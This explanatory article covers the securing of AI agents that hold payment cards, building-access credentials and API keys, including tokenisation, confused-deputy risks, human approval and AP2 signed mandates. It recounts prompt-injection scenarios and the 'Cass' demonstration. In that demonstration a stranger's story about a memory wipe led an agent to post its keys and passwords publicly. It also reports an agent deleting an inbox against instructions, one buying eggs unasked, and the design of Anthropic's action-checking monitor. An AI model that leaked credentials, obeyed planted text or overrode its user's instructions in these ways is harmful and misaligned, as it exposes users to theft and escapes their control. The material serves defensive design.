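# Securing AI agents that hold payment cards, building access and other real-world credentials

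## How cards, door credentials and software keys give an agent authority

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to take actions through tools, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. Businesses and private users have begun to give agents the means to act outside the computer, such as payment card numbers, digital door keys, and logins to the software that runs machines. Anyone who does so has to decide how much the agent may do, how to revoke its authority, and how to find out afterwards what happened.

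Computer scientists have written since the 1970s about how much authority a program should have, and banks and building managers have long dealt with lost cards and badges. The new element is an AI agent that holds these credentials, interprets free text and then acts, possibly differently each time. Most published work on such agents concerns payments. Much less covers doors and robots, which limits what anyone can claim about them.

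### An assistant with two errands

An office manager might ask an AI assistant to buy printer paper and toner for under $200 and let the courier in when the delivery comes that afternoon. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online identity), distinguishes agents from chatbots by their ability to act. An agent acts on decisions it makes while the model is running. The manager's assistant is an agent by this definition because it will place an order and open a door.

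For both errands, the agent needs a credential, which is anything a system accepts as proof that the holder may act, such as a card number, badge or password. Many are bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds them, with no further proof of identity. Much of the vocabulary in this area goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It defines a "capability", a close relative of the bearer credential, as an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter's right to use a particular object. A card number is far from unforgeable, because anyone who has seen it can copy it.

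The manager could give the agent her own card number and login, but the shop and the door system would then treat the agent's requests as hers. South calls this impersonation and argues instead for delegation, in which the agent receives part of a person's authority and stays recognisable as a separate party. In practice, the agent presents an access token (a short piece of data that a service checks before acting on a request) that identifies both the user and the agent. The difference matters most when something has gone wrong, because services today often log an agent's request exactly as they would log the user's own.

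Delegation needs a scope, the set of limits on what the agent may do. Here the limits are a sum of money, a kind of goods, one door and one afternoon. People state these limits in ordinary sentences, which have to be turned into fields and numbers that machines can enforce. A click on a "buy" button is a clear act by a known person, but "Let the courier in" leaves the assistant to work out which courier, through which door and for how long. South treats this ambiguity as a main reason why agents need new methods of authorisation. The scope should also shrink when the assistant delegates to another agent. If it passes on only the price comparison, the second agent doesn't need access to the door.

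Revocation means withdrawing a credential or a delegation before it expires. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder described the problem of an owner withdrawing access to a file while somebody is using it. Letting the user finish may expose the data, but cutting the user off immediately may ruin their work. A manager faces the same problem when revoking an assistant's authority halfway through a checkout.

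### From the card to the bank and back

When the assistant submits its order, the shop sends a payment request to its acquirer. Acquirers are the banks that serve merchants, and issuers are the banks that serve cardholders' accounts (Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, 2013). According to *How CAS Works*, a page by the US Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service on the government's card service, the acquirer or its processor (a company that handles the messages) receives the request and sends it through the card network to the issuer. The issuer approves or declines it, and the answer returns to the shop.

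When the issuer approves a payment, it places a hold on the cardholder's funds, according to the payment processor Worldpay. The money moves later, during clearing and settlement, when the banks exchange the transaction details and settle their accounts. This arrangement helps limit an agent because the issuer is separate from the agent and can refuse a payment. The issuer can judge the merchant, amount and card, but it usually doesn't know that the manager asked the agent for paper and toner.

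The weak point is the card number itself, 15 to 19 digits that identify the issuer and the account. Since 2014 the card industry has had a common specification for replacing it with a payment token, a substitute number that stands for the card in a limited setting. Pandy and Crowe (2018), in *Industry Perspectives on the Evolution of EMV Payment Tokenization*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, set out the mechanism:

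- A token service provider, with the issuer's authorisation, generates the token and stores its link to the card number in a protected database, the token vault. In the United States the card networks were at first the only providers.
- The merchant receives the token in place of the card number and sends it along the usual route.
- The provider maps the token back to the card number so that the issuer can authorise the payment.
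- Each transaction may also carry a cryptogram, a code valid for that transaction only, so that a thief who records the message cannot replay it.

The shop therefore never holds the card number. EMVCo is a standards body that six card networks own jointly. According to its guide *EMV® Payment Tokenisation* (2024), EMVCo's tokens cover the whole route from the cardholder's dealings with the merchant to the issuer, while older schemes may cover only the stretch between merchant and acquirer. The provider can tie a token to one device, one merchant or one use, so a token that works only at the stationery shop is of little value to anyone else.

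Those restrictions concern where and how a token works. Pandy and Crowe's examples are the type of payment, the merchant and the presence of a valid cryptogram. They don't include an amount or a list of goods, so the manager's $200 limit needs another mechanism, such as a spending control at the issuer.

Tokens also change how to withdraw authority. If a phone goes missing, the provider can delete the phone's token without replacing the card. According to EMVCo, when a bank replaces a card, the tokens that merchants have on file can move to the new number without any action by the cardholder. This is convenient for subscriptions, but it means that reliably cutting off an agent requires deleting its token, not just replacing the card.

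### From the badge to the lock

An access control system consists of the readers, controllers and management software that decide which credential opens which door. According to *The Basics of Physical Access Control* (Brennan, 2024), a primer for the Security Industry Association, a person presents a badge, fob or phone to the reader, which sends the credential's data to the controller in binary. The controller checks whether that credential has permission for that door at that time and, if so, releases the lock. A switch in the frame reports whether the door is open, and a motion sensor or push bar lets people out.

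Administrators use the management software behind the controllers to add and revoke access, set hours and read the log of events such as "Access Granted" or "Door Forced Open". This chain is shorter than the one for payment cards, and in a typical office a single organisation runs all of it, with no outside bank checking the request.

The assistant could let the courier in by using a digital key to the front door once. It could also log in to the management software and either unlock the door from there or issue the courier a temporary pass. An administrator's login would give the assistant far more authority than the key. Unless someone has restricted it, that login can change access to every door on the system, when the office manager wanted only one opened.

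Digital keys make it easier to grant limited access. Vennavaram, a product manager at the testing company UL Solutions, writes in *The growing safety responsibility behind digital locks* that an owner can issue, change or revoke these keys without touching the lock, but that one weakness in a connected system can affect many doors and sites at once.

How quickly a revocation takes effect depends on where the system checks credentials. Some locks and controllers use only a locally stored list, while others check a server or receive updates from one. The US government guide *Physical Access Control Systems 101* reports that agencies with standalone systems see delays when they transfer or terminate credentials, because each site keeps its own records. In the networked alternative it describes, administrators can end a person's access from one place, and the system regularly fetches lists of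 revoked certificates.

A door connected to a network may still open without a fresh check of the credential. Some secure controllers generally validate credentials from cached information, according to the *Physical Access Control Systems (PACS) Customer Ordering Guide* (2025) from GSA, the US government's purchasing agency. A cache keeps doors working when the network fails, but a withdrawn badge may go on opening them until the next update. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted the system to check every access for authority, and they told designers to be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

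### Where an API key differs

An API key is a string that one program sends to another to show that it may use a service. South classes API keys as static, shared secrets, meaning that the string stays the same from one request to the next and both sides know it. Anyone who copies a key can use it, as with a bare card number. Unlike a card number, a key has no card network or issuer behind it. The service that accepts the key normally checks it directly, and the owner can usually cancel it there.

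What a stolen key can do depends on the service. A key to a weather forecast exposes very little, but a key to the office's access control software opens doors, so a software credential can also give physical access. South also describes gateways that exchange a detailed agent token for the simple API key that an older service expects. The gateway then has to enforce the limits on the agent, because the service receives only the key.

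### Theft, deception and misjudgement

Securing an agent is more than one job, though people often speak of it as one. At least three different things can go wrong with the manager's errands, and a fix for one may not help with another.

Someone may steal the secret, for example by copying a card number from the assistant's logs and using it to buy things. The defences are to use merchant-bound tokens and one-time cryptograms, which make the copy useless to a thief, and to revoke the stolen credential quickly.

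An attacker may instead mislead the agent through prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads so that it acts for the attacker and not for its user. The stationery shop's page might contain a line, invisible to human visitors, telling assistants to add a costly warranty. An email about the delivery might include a note that the courier also needs access to the server room. The attack is possible because a language model receives the manager's request and the web page's text as one sequence of words, with no reliable marker of which words carry her authority. The defences against theft don't help, because the real agent presents a real token from the right device with a fresh cryptogram and passes every check.

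The UK government body CPNI recommends automatic access control partly because people cannot easily fool, sweet-talk or threaten it as they could a security guard. An office that puts a language model in charge of its doors reintroduces this weakness, because strangers can persuade the model to let them in.

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on another party's behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case involving a compiler, a program that translates code, at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory so that it could store usage statistics there, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler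 had permission, and the billing records were lost.

Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own standing permission, with no way to keep them apart. Patching the problem with a list of forbidden file names would have required an update for each new sensitive file, and a command for switching between two authorities was not enough once some programs needed more than two. The rules for opening a file eventually contained fourteen logical operators. Hardy instead proposed capabilities, in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense. The user would give the compiler a ticket that both identified the output file and permitted writing to it, so a user without rights to the billing file would have no ticket to give.

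*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from the security company Semgrep, applies the argument to AI agents and recommends the same solution. This solves part of the problem, since an assistant that holds only a ticket for the front door cannot open the server room, even if an email tells it to. But the compiler only had to be kept away from the wrong file, whereas an agent can also misuse a permission it is supposed to have. An assistant with a valid ticket to spend $200 at the stationery shop can still be misled into buying $200 worth of the wrong things.

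The remaining failure is a mistake by the assistant, with no attacker involved. It might misread the printer model and order toner that does not fit, or open the door to a courier who has come to the wrong building. Filters for hostile text would not prevent these mistakes, because there is no hostile text. Spending limits help, as does having a person check the order before it goes out. A shop will usually take back the toner, but a stranger's entry to the building cannot be undone.

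Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege applies to all these cases: every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They recommended it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, though it does not prevent the error. The principle is harder to apply to an agent than to a compiler, because an agent is useful for handling what its user did not foresee, and the user must therefore guess in advance what it will need. South acknowledges this conflict and notes that having the agent ask for permission as needs arise also has a problem, since people who face a stream of requests start to approve them by reflex.

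### Who should hold the authority

One view is that a person should keep the credential and approve each payment or door opening, while the agent only prepares it. Another is that the agent should carry a signed, limited permission that others check before anything happens, as in the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025. The third is that some failures will get past any control, so it is sensible to cap the losses and repay the people who suffer them.

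## The view that a person should keep the credential

The most cautious way to shop with an agent is to let it search and fill in forms while a person keeps control of the payment. In one version, the agent prepares an order and stops at the checkout, where a person logs in, enters the card number and pays. In the other, the agent places the order itself, but only after a person has approved that specific order. A wallet or payment app holds the card details and releases them when the person approves.

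An assistant that never receives a card number cannot leak it. A hostile web page may still trick it into filling the cart with the wrong things, but the office manager has a chance to notice before any money is spent. She can also catch ordinary mistakes, because she knows which printer the office owns. If she completes the purchase herself, no new systems are needed, since shops and banks already handle such payments.

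Responsibility is also clearer when the customer clicks "buy" herself, because the click shows every party what she authorised and when, according to Mastercard's May 2026 report *Encoding trust & control in the agentic world*. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity company Nametag, told the personal finance publication Kiplinger that banks hold customers responsible for what they authorise an AI to buy. He recommends giving agents read-only access. His company has an interest in stricter identity checks, but if customers do have to pay for a wrong purchase, they have good reason to check it before it is made.

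The drawback is that the agent must interrupt the person whenever it needs the credential. In 2025 a columnist tried Operator, an early browsing agent from OpenAI, and wrote in a review carried by the NZ Herald that its constant pausing for information was one of its biggest limitations. The person may also be unavailable, for example if the office manager is in a meeting when the courier rings.

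### What Hannah Fry's agent gave away

A 2026 demonstration showed what can happen when an agent holds the credentials. Hannah Fry, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge, and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis built an agent with OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to a user's computer and accounts. Twyman's *Why AI Agents Are Either the Best or Worst Thing* quotes Fry's video narration, in which she says they gave the agent a name, a bank card and a couple of weeks to show what it could do. The agent also had email and social media accounts, according to Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026).

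The agent, which named itself Cass, began with small errands. When told about a pothole in Greenwich, it complained to the council and also wrote to Fry's member of Parliament, signing the letter with Fry's real name, which she had not expected. When told to buy 50 paperclips, it found a bargain but could not get past the anti-bot checks, and it ran up more than $100 in AI usage fees. It then designed a novelty mug and opened an online shop. The team threatened to switch it off and erase its memory unless it sold a mug by 9 a.m. It sent pitches to a newspaper's technology editor and the Science Museum but sold nothing.

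The leak came from a separate test. In a WhatsApp group, the team introduced Cass to "George", a software engineer who was really Fry using another phone number, and told it not to share anything sensitive with him. George claimed that Cass's memory was about to be wiped and that only full disclosure could restore it. Cass then revealed its API keys, usernames and passwords, and posted them on a public website. Ali, a team member quoted by the website Claw Times, says Cass also disclosed most of the group's earlier conversation. He doesn't list the card number among the things Cass disclosed, but the password to a shop account can be enough to spend on a card stored there.

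Fry's team staged this demonstration: they chose the pressure, played the attacker and presented the result to a general audience. It shows that an agent like this can give its secrets to a stranger who tells it a simple story, even when explicitly told not to. It can't show how often that would happen, because it involved one agent and one successful deception, with no comparison between models or set-ups. It also doesn't show that Cass wanted to survive, since the model may have taken George's story as a good reason to comply.

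Researchers from Harvard, MIT and elsewhere tested OpenClaw agents more systematically in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave the agents simulated personal data and then attacked them. According to Futurism's *That Escalated Quickly*, which said the paper had not yet been peer-reviewed, the agents obeyed strangers with false identities and leaked sensitive information. These attacks don't give a failure rate for everyday use either, but they make it unlikely that Cass was an isolated case.

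An attacker may be able to steal an agent's credentials without deceiving it. Krebs on Security's *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (2026) reports a warning from Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, that outsiders can read every credential an OpenClaw agent uses if its user leaves a misconfigured control page open to the internet.

Maginnis blamed the combination of access to private data and the internet with exposure to instructions from untrusted people. Keeping credentials away from the agent removes much of the private data that matters. Cass could not have given George any passwords if it had never received them. A rule requiring approval only for purchases would not have prevented the leak, which happened through a chat message and a web post.

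### What a sound approval involves

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting her inbox. Krebs on Security recounts that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Her instruction couldn't block the agent because it was only more text for the model to interpret. An approval step is dependable when separate software blocks the action until a person approves it.

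For the office manager's paper and toner, a sound approval would go roughly like this:

1. The assistant chooses the goods, and the shop returns a final order with prices.
2. A payment app takes the order data from the shop and shows it on a trusted display, meaning a screen that no language model controls. The manager sees the seller, the items and quantities, the full total with delivery and tax, the address, the card, and whether the charge will repeat.
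3. She approves with a fingerprint or PIN on a device that the assistant cannot operate.
4. The device signs the order. It uses a secret key to compute a code from the exact order data, together with an expiry time and a number that is valid once.
5. A party that can see both the signed order and the payment request checks that they match, and only then does the payment go ahead.

The signature ties her approval to one order. If the assistant later adds a warranty or changes the address, the check fails because the order no longer matches what she signed. Without the signature, she might approve one cart and pay for another. AP2 works similarly when the user is present, and calls the trusted display the Trusted Surface. Mastercard says Agent Pay, its system for agent purchases, similarly records the full order details and links the customer's confirmation to the order. For the courier, the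 display would have to show which door will open, for whom and for how long.

The assistant must not write the summary that the manager reads. If a hostile page has misled the assistant, its summary may be wrong in the same way as its order. "Paper and toner, $184" would look fine on the screen even if the order contained something else. The summary can also be wrong without an attack, since an assistant that has confused two printer models will describe the wrong toner as the right one.

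Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, met this problem when it built an automated checker for Claude Code, its programming agent. The checker is a second language model that reviews the agent's actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands but not the agent's explanations. The engineers removed these so that the agent could not persuade the checker to make a bad decision. When they included the explanations and tool results, the checker did worse on a test set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped. The test involved software, but a busy person could be just as easy to persuade.

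A trusted display doesn't make the order itself honest, and a shop can still build a cart that misleads the person approving it.

### What consumer agents ask for before a purchase

Google's auto browse is an agent that operates websites inside the Chrome browser. The user reviews a plan before the task starts. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the agent may then ask the user to take over for steps such as finalising a financial transaction, accepting terms of service or creating an account. For others, such as sending a message, it "aims to ask" for confirmation. Google says its safeguards do not guarantee protection against all risks, and warns that the agent may put the wrong quantity in a cart or report a task as finished when it isn't.

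A user may control the last payment step while the agent uses other credentials, such as the shop login. With permission, auto browse can sign in using passwords from Google's password manager, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. In the separate Gemini app, a user who presses "Buy" may have to link a Google account to the retailer. According to Google's *Get help with your shopping in Gemini Apps*, this link lets Google see loyalty information and manage the user's orders. A user who wants to approve each purchase should also check which accounts remain linked.

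OpenAI's ChatGPT agent uses both forms. On its help page, OpenAI advises people to enter passwords in "takeover mode", in which they control the browser themselves, rather than in the chat. According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, OpenAI also says that ChatGPT asks permission before a purchase and that the company has trained it to refuse bank transfers. A reviewer for Android Authority had the agent shop for pizza ingredients. It filled the cart within four minutes, then returned control to him for the login and card details. He decided not to enter them, so the order was not completed.

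Withholding the card number from an agent is a stronger protection than a rule that depends on the model's behaviour. According to AARP, OpenAI's Operator agent "went rogue" in 2025 and spent $31 on a dozen eggs. OpenAI tried a more fixed procedure the same year with Instant Checkout. By OpenAI's description, the user tapped "Buy" and confirmed the order, shipping and payment details inside ChatGPT. Mastercard reports that OpenAI had scaled the feature back by March 2026, after merchants complained of low conversion rates.

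Anthropic is moving away from having a person approve each action. In an October update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company said an automated check would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The check lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. The announcement has no separate rule for purchases.

### What consumers say they would allow

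Surveys suggest that most people want to keep the final step of a purchase for themselves, although the numbers depend heavily on the question. Mastercard cites a survey of 26,000 people in 16 countries in which 74% were open to an AI completing "specific commerce tasks" on request, 32% to an AI deciding what to buy while the consumer pays, and 9% to an AI purchasing independently within limits set by the consumer.

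Mastercard's footnotes attribute these figures to the consulting firm Accenture. The retail publication Chain Store Age reports that the tasks behind the 74% included negotiating deals and renewing subscriptions, on the condition that the consumer "remains in full control". That condition makes the figure hard to read as support for autonomous agents.

The payments news publisher PYMNTS found 24% of consumers willing to let an agent shop and pay, though its *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) gives no sample size. In a 2025 Worldpay survey of 8,000 people in seven countries, 44% wanted to review every purchase and 6% would trust an AI to buy something without checking in first, according to American Banker's *Agentic payments' Field of Dreams moment*.

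By contrast, 33% of respondents in another Mastercard survey would trust an agent to spend up to $1,000 without prior approval, according to Beet.TV's *Mastercard’s Nili Klenoff* (2026). That is more than three times the 9% in Mastercard's own report. The questions differ, and the samples may too. Trusting an agent up to a named sum may sound safer than "autonomous purchasing".

Mastercard sells services for agent payments and PYMNTS earns its money covering the payments industry, so both have a commercial interest in the subject. Even a low figure can serve that interest, since Mastercard's report presents lack of trust as the obstacle to growth and Mastercard's products as part of the remedy. All these surveys record what people say about a service that few of them have used. They show that people prefer to approve purchases, but do not measure how carefully people do so.

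### Approval by habit

The main objection to this view is that people approve requests reflexively, as South warned. The best measurements come from Claude Code. By default, it asked the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic at first reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. About 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permission prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

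A high approval rate is weak evidence of careless review, because most of the commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. An experiment by Anthropic gives stronger evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

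Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the prompts with its checker. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so they may have been less careful than people spending their own money. Even so, the result is bad enough that a confirmation button shouldn't count as a safeguard just because it exists.

Defenders of approval can reply that people should be asked to approve only rare, high-stakes actions. Data on larger decisions gives this some support. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger. The experiment also suggests that fewer prompts would not be enough, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands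 even early in a session.

A purchase may be easier to judge than a shell command. The manager knows what toner costs and can notice an unfamiliar shop, whereas a dangerous command can look much like a safe one. How much this helps is unknown, because Anthropic's experiment did not include purchases.

Anthropic doesn't claim that its checker can replace a careful person. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, the checker missed 17%. Anthropic called the checker "arguably a regression" for anyone who already reviews every action with care. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on, which is close to what the defenders of approval propose.

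If a person approves only high-stakes actions, software outside the agent has to apply a rule for deciding which actions those are. A threshold of $200 per order would not stop five orders of $150, so the rule must also track the total. Doors need more than a price threshold, because letting in a stranger costs nothing at the time. No one reviews what the agent does below the threshold, so something else has to limit it there.

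## The view that an agent should carry a signed, limited permission

For purchases below the threshold for human approval, something other than the agent's own judgement has to limit what it buys. Supporters of signed permissions assume that someone will eventually deceive the agent. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes preventing prompt injection as infeasible and therefore treats every language model involved in a payment as a potential attacker.

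On that assumption, the office manager should sign a mandate, a digital statement of what the assistant may buy, from whom and for how much, rather than give it a card and hope that it behaves. The shop and the payment companies then check each order against the mandate before any money moves. The assistant still never holds the card number, and if a hostile page misleads it, the checks should keep the loss within the limits she signed. She needs to concentrate only when she sets those limits, and can then leave the assistant to place the orders.

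Nishant Kaushik is chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, which replace passwords with a secret key on the user's device. He argues that today's payment systems assume a person is present at the checkout and make little provision for consent given in advance. Banks and regulators still need to know what an absent customer authorised and whether the purchase stayed within those limits. His organisation is writing standards for such payments, so he is an advocate as well as an expert.

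### Acting for a user without posing as one

In the OpenID Foundation's paper, South argues that agents in general should act under delegated authority rather than impersonate their users. When an agent acts on a user's behalf, a service has to verify the agent software's identity and confirm that the user delegated the task.

OAuth, the common standard for letting one program use a person's account on another service, already does much of this. South considers it adequate where one organisation controls everything and the user is present, as when a company's agent reads the company's own files. It may be inadequate when an agent works across several organisations or keeps working after the user has left. A purchase can involve both. The shop, the card network and the bank are separate companies, and none of them saw the user give her instructions, so the agent has to carry the permission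 in a form each of them can check.

South also writes that an agent can bypass such controls by clicking and typing on a website, because the checks are built into APIs. If it fills in an ordinary checkout form with a stored card, it isn't asked for a mandate.

### How AP2 divides the checking

Version 0.2 of AP2 came out in April 2026 and added purchases while the user is away, as Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, explain in an outside security analysis. The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has five roles:

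- The shopping agent finds the goods, fills the cart and carries the mandates to the other parties.
- The Trusted Surface, AP2's name for the trusted display, shows the user what she is about to authorise and creates the signed mandate once she agrees.
- The merchant signs the final cart and checks that the agent may buy those items.
- The credential provider, for example a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment. It checks the payment limits and releases a payment token for the purchase.
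- The merchant payment processor handles the merchant's side of the payment and checks that the token belongs to this purchase.

Unlike the Trusted Surface, merchants and payment companies may use a language model to communicate, but their checks must run in deterministic code, which always gives the same answer for the same input. Persuasive text therefore cannot make a check treat $135 as less than $120.

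AP2 lets one company play several or all of the five roles. This is convenient, but a company that supplies the agent, the display and the wallet would be checking its own agent.

There are two types of mandate. The checkout mandate covers the goods, and the merchant checks it. The payment mandate covers the money, and the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network check it. Each type has an open form, which sets limits, and a closed form, which authorises one finished order. Some guides, such as Zinc's *What Is AP2?*, use the older names of intent, cart and payment mandates. Roughly, the open mandates replace the intent mandate, the closed checkout mandate replaces the cart mandate, and the payment mandate keeps its name.

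After the merchant signs the final cart, both closed mandates include a hash of that signed cart. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and changing even one character of the data gives a different code. The hash ties both mandates to the same order, so nobody can take permission to pay for shoes and use it for a television. Payment companies can also confirm which order they are dealing with without seeing its contents.

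An open mandate also identifies the one agent that may use it by including that agent's public key. A digital signature is made with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. To use an open mandate, the agent has to sign the closed one with its private key, so a thief who copies only the open mandate can't spend anything with it.

This protection depends on where the private key is stored. AP2 suggests putting ordinary code between the language model and the key, so that the code checks each closed mandate before signing it.

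The user's approval also needs a signature. Her phone or wallet can sign with a credential from an issuer that the other parties trust. Alternatively, the company that provides the agent can show her the terms on its own display and sign with its own key. The second method takes less preparation, but the signature proves only that the company vouches for her approval, so every shop and payment company has to decide whether to believe the company.

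### From approval to receipt

When the user is present, she approves the finished order on the Trusted Surface, much as the office manager approved the paper and toner. That approval creates both closed mandates directly, with no open ones. AP2 concedes that an ordinary online checkout can often do the same job. The protocol adds more when the user is away:

1. The agent turns her request into an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. The Trusted Surface shows her the limits, and she approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and leaves.
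2. The agent later fills a cart, and the merchant signs it.
3. The agent's software creates the two closed mandates and signs them with the agent's key.
4. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks the signatures and the limits and returns a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and both checkout mandates to the merchant, which compares them with its cart and starts the payment.
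6. The processor checks that the token matches the cart and processes the payment.
7. The merchant issues a checkout receipt and the processor a payment receipt. Both receipts are signed and record either success or an error.

If a shop or credential provider can't verify one of the limits, it may return an error that brings the user back to approve the finished order herself. The agent's software can check the receipts to see whether it has already used a mandate, and the receipts can also serve as evidence in a dispute.

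### One pair of running shoes

Suppose a runner asks her agent to buy one pair of running shoes in the next 24 hours, for at most $120, from one of two shops, Northside or Harbour. The open checkout mandate lists the two shops, the acceptable shoes and a quantity of one. The open payment mandate lists the same shops, a maximum of $120 and her card. It also contains the hash of the open checkout mandate, so nobody can use the payment mandate for a different task.

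Both mandates expire after 24 hours. AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish the job, and its sample mandates last one hour. A short period also helps if she changes her mind and can't withdraw the mandate in time.

AP2 identifies goods by item number, so someone has to list in the checkout mandate the particular models of running shoe she would accept, in her size. In practice, the agent proposes the list. If a hostile page has already misled the agent, the list may include the wrong shoes, and she has to spot them on the display before she signs. Aviv and colleagues concentrate on attacks of this sort, which leave every signature valid.

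Once she has signed, the checks work as follows:

| What the agent tries | Who should refuse | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A listed pair for $135 | The credential provider or the card network | The amount is over the $120 maximum |
| A pair from a third shop | The credential provider, and the shop itself | The shop is on neither list |
| A cart that changes after the agent signs | The merchant, then the processor | The hash no longer matches |
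| A cart with socks added before the agent signs | The merchant | The socks are not on the list of goods |
| A second pair | The agent's own software; payment companies may also refuse | The agent has already used the mandate |
| Any pair after 24 hours | Every party that checks a mandate | The mandates have expired |

AP2's checkout mandate has no field for a price limit, so Northside's own checks could approve the $135 pair. The sale fails because the credential provider won't release a token. The limit applies to the total payment, so a $115 pair with $8 delivery also fails.

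A misled agent could write $119 in the payment mandate for the $135 cart. The credential provider may not notice, since the mandate identifies the cart only by its hash. Northside or its processor would then have to notice that the token does not cover the bill, which a shop has good reason to check. Keeping the price limit out of the checkout mandate also means a shop with an outside processor need not learn that she would have paid $120.

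A merchant has less reason to enforce the list of goods. If the agent puts $95 shoes and $20 socks in the cart, the $115 total and the payee both satisfy the payment mandate. Only the merchant compares the items with the list, and it earns more by selling the unlisted socks. The runner could still use the signed mandates to dispute the charge.

The limit of one purchase is the hardest to enforce. Harbour doesn't know what Northside has sold, so the shops can't enforce it. AP2 relies mainly on the agent's software, which must not present the open mandate again unless it holds a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. Credential providers, networks and processors "MAY" reject a second use, but they don't have to.

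One passage in the documentation gives this duty to the agent's "non-deterministic portion", meaning the language model. That makes little sense in a protocol that treats the model as a potential attacker. In their analysis, Aviv and colleagues more strictly require that the parties checking mandates accept each closed mandate only once, and that an open mandate yield several purchases only if its terms allow repeated use. A wallet could meet this requirement for every purchase made through it by keeping its own record of used mandates.

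### A weekly budget

A permission for repeated purchases is harder to express. Suppose the office manager lets her assistant spend up to $150 a week on supplies, in as many orders as it needs. AP2 has a recurrence rule, which sets how often the agent may use a mandate, and a budget, which caps the total. Before each payment, the party checking the budget adds the new amount to the earlier ones and refuses the payment if the sum exceeds the budget.

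The budget covers the whole life of the mandate and does not reset each week. If the manager signs a four-week mandate for $600 with purchases on demand, the assistant can spend all $600 on the first day. If she instead allows one purchase a week of up to $150, the weekly limit holds, but the assistant can't place a second order if the toner runs out on Thursday. A new seven-day mandate every Monday gives her the limit she wants, but she has to approve one 52 times a year.

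Developers may add their own types of limit to AP2, such as a budget that resets weekly. A party that doesn't recognise a limit has to treat it as failed, which prevents an outdated system from ignoring the budget and approving the payment. A new type of limit therefore works only where everyone involved supports it.

AP2 defines the maximum for a single payment as a whole number of cents, so $120 becomes 12,000. But one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, which appears to be in dollars, as does the example budget of 1000.00. A developer who confused the two units could set a limit 100 times too high or too low.

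Someone also has to keep track of what the agent has already spent. If the manager's mandate allows two cards from different wallets, neither wallet has a record of the total. To address this, a 2026 draft framework from EMVCo proposes "Intent Services", which would keep a shared record of what the customer has authorised. The companies in a payment could look up and update this record. That would make a cumulative limit easier to enforce, but it might also bring together details that AP2 is designed to keep separate between the shop and the payment companies. EMVCo invited comments on the draft until 30 September.

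### Tokens, brokers and keys in hardware

AP2 needs several companies to understand the same mandates. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe announced on 29 September 2025, is more compact. It uses a "SharedPaymentToken" to connect a chat interface directly to the merchant's checkout and to a single payment system, Stripe's, according to *Protocol Deep Dive*, an online guide to AP2.

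When one company both issues a token and processes the charge, it can enforce limits from its own records, and the shop doesn't have to check a chain of signatures. But everyone has to rely on that company's record of what the user allowed. OpenAI used the protocol for Instant Checkout, which it later scaled back, so members of the public have used this approach, though they still had to confirm each order.

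A credential broker is a separate program that hides an existing secret from the agent. When the assistant asks to log in to the stationery shop, the broker adds the password to the outgoing request. The language model never sees the password, so it can't give it to a stranger as Cass did. In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) lists vaults and proxies of this kind among existing tools but notes that the secrets inside them are still bearer credentials and that no common standard exists.

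Anyone who breaks into the broker can use those secrets elsewhere. The broker also needs rules about which requests should get the password. If it adds the password to everything the assistant sends to the shop, a misled assistant can place a bad order even though it never sees the password.

Many agent tools lack even this protection. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools and data. Of these servers, 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth.

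Ganesan's own design, the Agent Authenticator, replaces shared secrets with keys that never leave the computer's secure hardware. A separate program creates a different key there for each service, and the hardware signs with it. The design is modeled on passkeys, where the browser identifies which website requested the sign-in, so a person can't sign in to a fake site by mistake. In Ganesan's design, the software that runs the agent identifies the service by taking the address from the live connection, so an agent that follows a link to a fake shop has no key that works there.

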